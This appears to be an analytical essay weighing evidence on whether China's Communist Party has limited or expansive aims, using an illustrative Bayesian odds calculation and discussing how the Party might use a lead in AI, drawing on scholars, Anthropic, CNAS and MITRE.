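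Foreign scholars disagree about how far to trust Chinese texts. Kang, Wong and Chan (2025), in *What Does China Want?*, drew on 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches and concluded that China is a status quo power whose aims are limited to its borders, its sovereignty and its foreign economic relations. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, replied that they had found only what China says it wants. Kang and his colleagues had argued that the words at least show what Beijing wants its own people to believe, but Gruffydd-Jones points out that a government need not believe what it wants its people to believe.

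Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?* objects that people who dismiss China's peaceful statements as propaganda discard half the evidence. The statements are evidence, but it is hard to judge how much weight they deserve. A small calculation with invented numbers gives a rough idea.

Suppose that the Party's aims are either limited or expansive, and that before looking at the debate an observer thinks the two equally likely. The odds are then 1:1. If the aims are limited, the observer expects an open debate about leadership with probability 0.9. If they are expansive, a debate is less likely but still quite possible, because leaders who have settled on a goal may let professors argue about methods, or may like the impression it makes abroad. Call that probability 0.6. The observer then sees an open debate and updates the odds:

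new odds = old odds × (0.9 ÷ 0.6) = 1:1 × 1.5 = 3:2

Odds of 3:2 are a probability of 60 per cent, so belief in limited aims rises only from 50 to 60 per cent. The same result comes from imagining 200 possible Chinas, 100 with limited aims and 100 without. If 90 of the first group and 60 of the second have an open debate, then 90 of the 150 with an open debate, or 60 per cent, have limited aims.

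A suspicious observer who gave limited aims a 20 per cent chance would raise that only to about 27 per cent. Moving from even odds to 90 per cent confidence would require evidence nine times as likely under limited aims as under expansive ones. The debate is much weaker evidence than that, because both kinds of government might allow it.

The absence of open calls for domination is even weaker evidence that the Party's aims are limited. If the probability of seeing no such calls is 0.95 when its aims are limited, and still 0.9 when they are expansive because censors would block them, an observer who starts out 50 per cent confident that the aims are limited should move only to about 51 per cent.

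Reading more scholars would add little, because five who disagree are mostly one piece of evidence, namely that the Party allows this kind of disagreement. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 five times would bring the observer to 88 per cent, but only by mistakenly counting that evidence five times. Similarly, a collection of 12,000 articles gives a very good measure of what China says without narrowing the gap that Gruffydd-Jones describes.

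The example is also too simple because its 60 per cent refers only to what the leaders want now. The Party may have no settled plan for a lead it does not have, and its aims could grow with its opportunities.

### What do outside analysts expect?

Anthropic is much more confident about how the Party would use an AI lead than the calculation would justify, because it bases its view on the Party's actions. It cites the surveillance of Xinjiang's population with facial recognition and biometric data, the hacking of foreign companies and governments, the export of surveillance technology to other autocrats, and the army's purchase of Chinese AI models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out their repression, and Anthropic fears that powerful AI will remove that limit. It calls the prospect of the Party leading in AI one of the greatest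 threats to a good outcome.

This is better evidence than speeches, but most of it bears on the fourth use, securing the regime. Less of it bears on how China would treat the rest of the world from a position of overwhelming strength. The paper's two scenarios for 2028 don't cover that case either. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, the bad one, Chinese models are still a few months behind, but China puts them to use faster at home and sells cheap AI widely abroad, which gives the Party significant influence over those markets. The introduction mentions China overtaking America, but the scenario doesn't include that. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter controls on their chips, so it gains if readers are alarmed.

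Stokes, writing for CNAS, is less certain about what Beijing is trying to build. Stokes compares the evidence with four interpretations and finds a mixture of them. General AI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will. A year or so earlier, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke had argued more firmly in The Wire China that China was not racing towards general AI, and that its leaders wanted AI mainly for economic development. If general AI has become a higher priority since then, the leaders' intentions for AI were not fixed in 2025 and may not be fixed now.

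Stokes considers a phase in which one country has general AI and the other does not. He adds that this phase may not be clearly separate from the others, because it may be hard to tell when general AI has arrived. The Party might then start using a lead before it had decided what to use it for.

### Would the leaders have a real choice?

If China led in AI, its leaders would face many decisions that their doctrine does not settle. Even if Xi wants China to be pre-eminent without policing the world, as Tsang and Cheung believe, someone would have to decide whether a country that recognises Taiwan can buy China's best medical AI, and whether that country's hospitals can keep using it during a dispute with China. Scholars could help to work out the details, as they did with the Belt and Road, and they have already published arguments for several different answers.

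The Party's leaders also differ from one another. *China's Strategic Vision*, by the American research corporation MITRE, argues that the Party wants a world centred on China, but it also records a large change between Hu's leadership and Xi's. Wen Jiabao, premier under Hu, said that China never saw its development as a model. In 2017 Xi offered China's path to other countries as a "new option". The Party took these nearly opposite positions within a few years, under the same constitutional promise never to seek hegemony. How it used an AI lead in 2035 could depend a good deal on who was in charge.

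Those who doubt that the choice is real can point to the Party's survival, which the scholars do not debate and which Tsang and Cheung rank above all its other aims. Leaders who put survival first would use AI for control at home, whatever professors said about humane authority. They might also use it abroad. MITRE argues that the Party treats foreign criticism as a threat to its legitimacy and already punishes people abroad who say things it dislikes. With a large AI lead, it could watch and pressure many more of them with little effort, so protecting the regime could grow into coercing people around the world without anyone having proposed it.

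Rivals could narrow the Party's choice further. If Washington prepared to sabotage a Chinese breakthrough, Beijing might decide to use its lead before losing it, and few would listen to scholars who favoured patience. MITRE quotes Xi saying in 2016 that "whoever controls standards occupies the commanding high ground", which suggests that he saw sharing technology as a source of power well before he offered AI as a public good.

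This argument is strong on what the Party would do at home but weaker on the rest of the world, because punishing critics falls far short of commanding governments, and pressure can fail, as it did against South Korea. AI might make such pressure work better, but the leaders would still have to decide each time whether the gain was worth making enemies. The scholars have given them plenty of conflicting advice on that question, but very little on surveillance at home.
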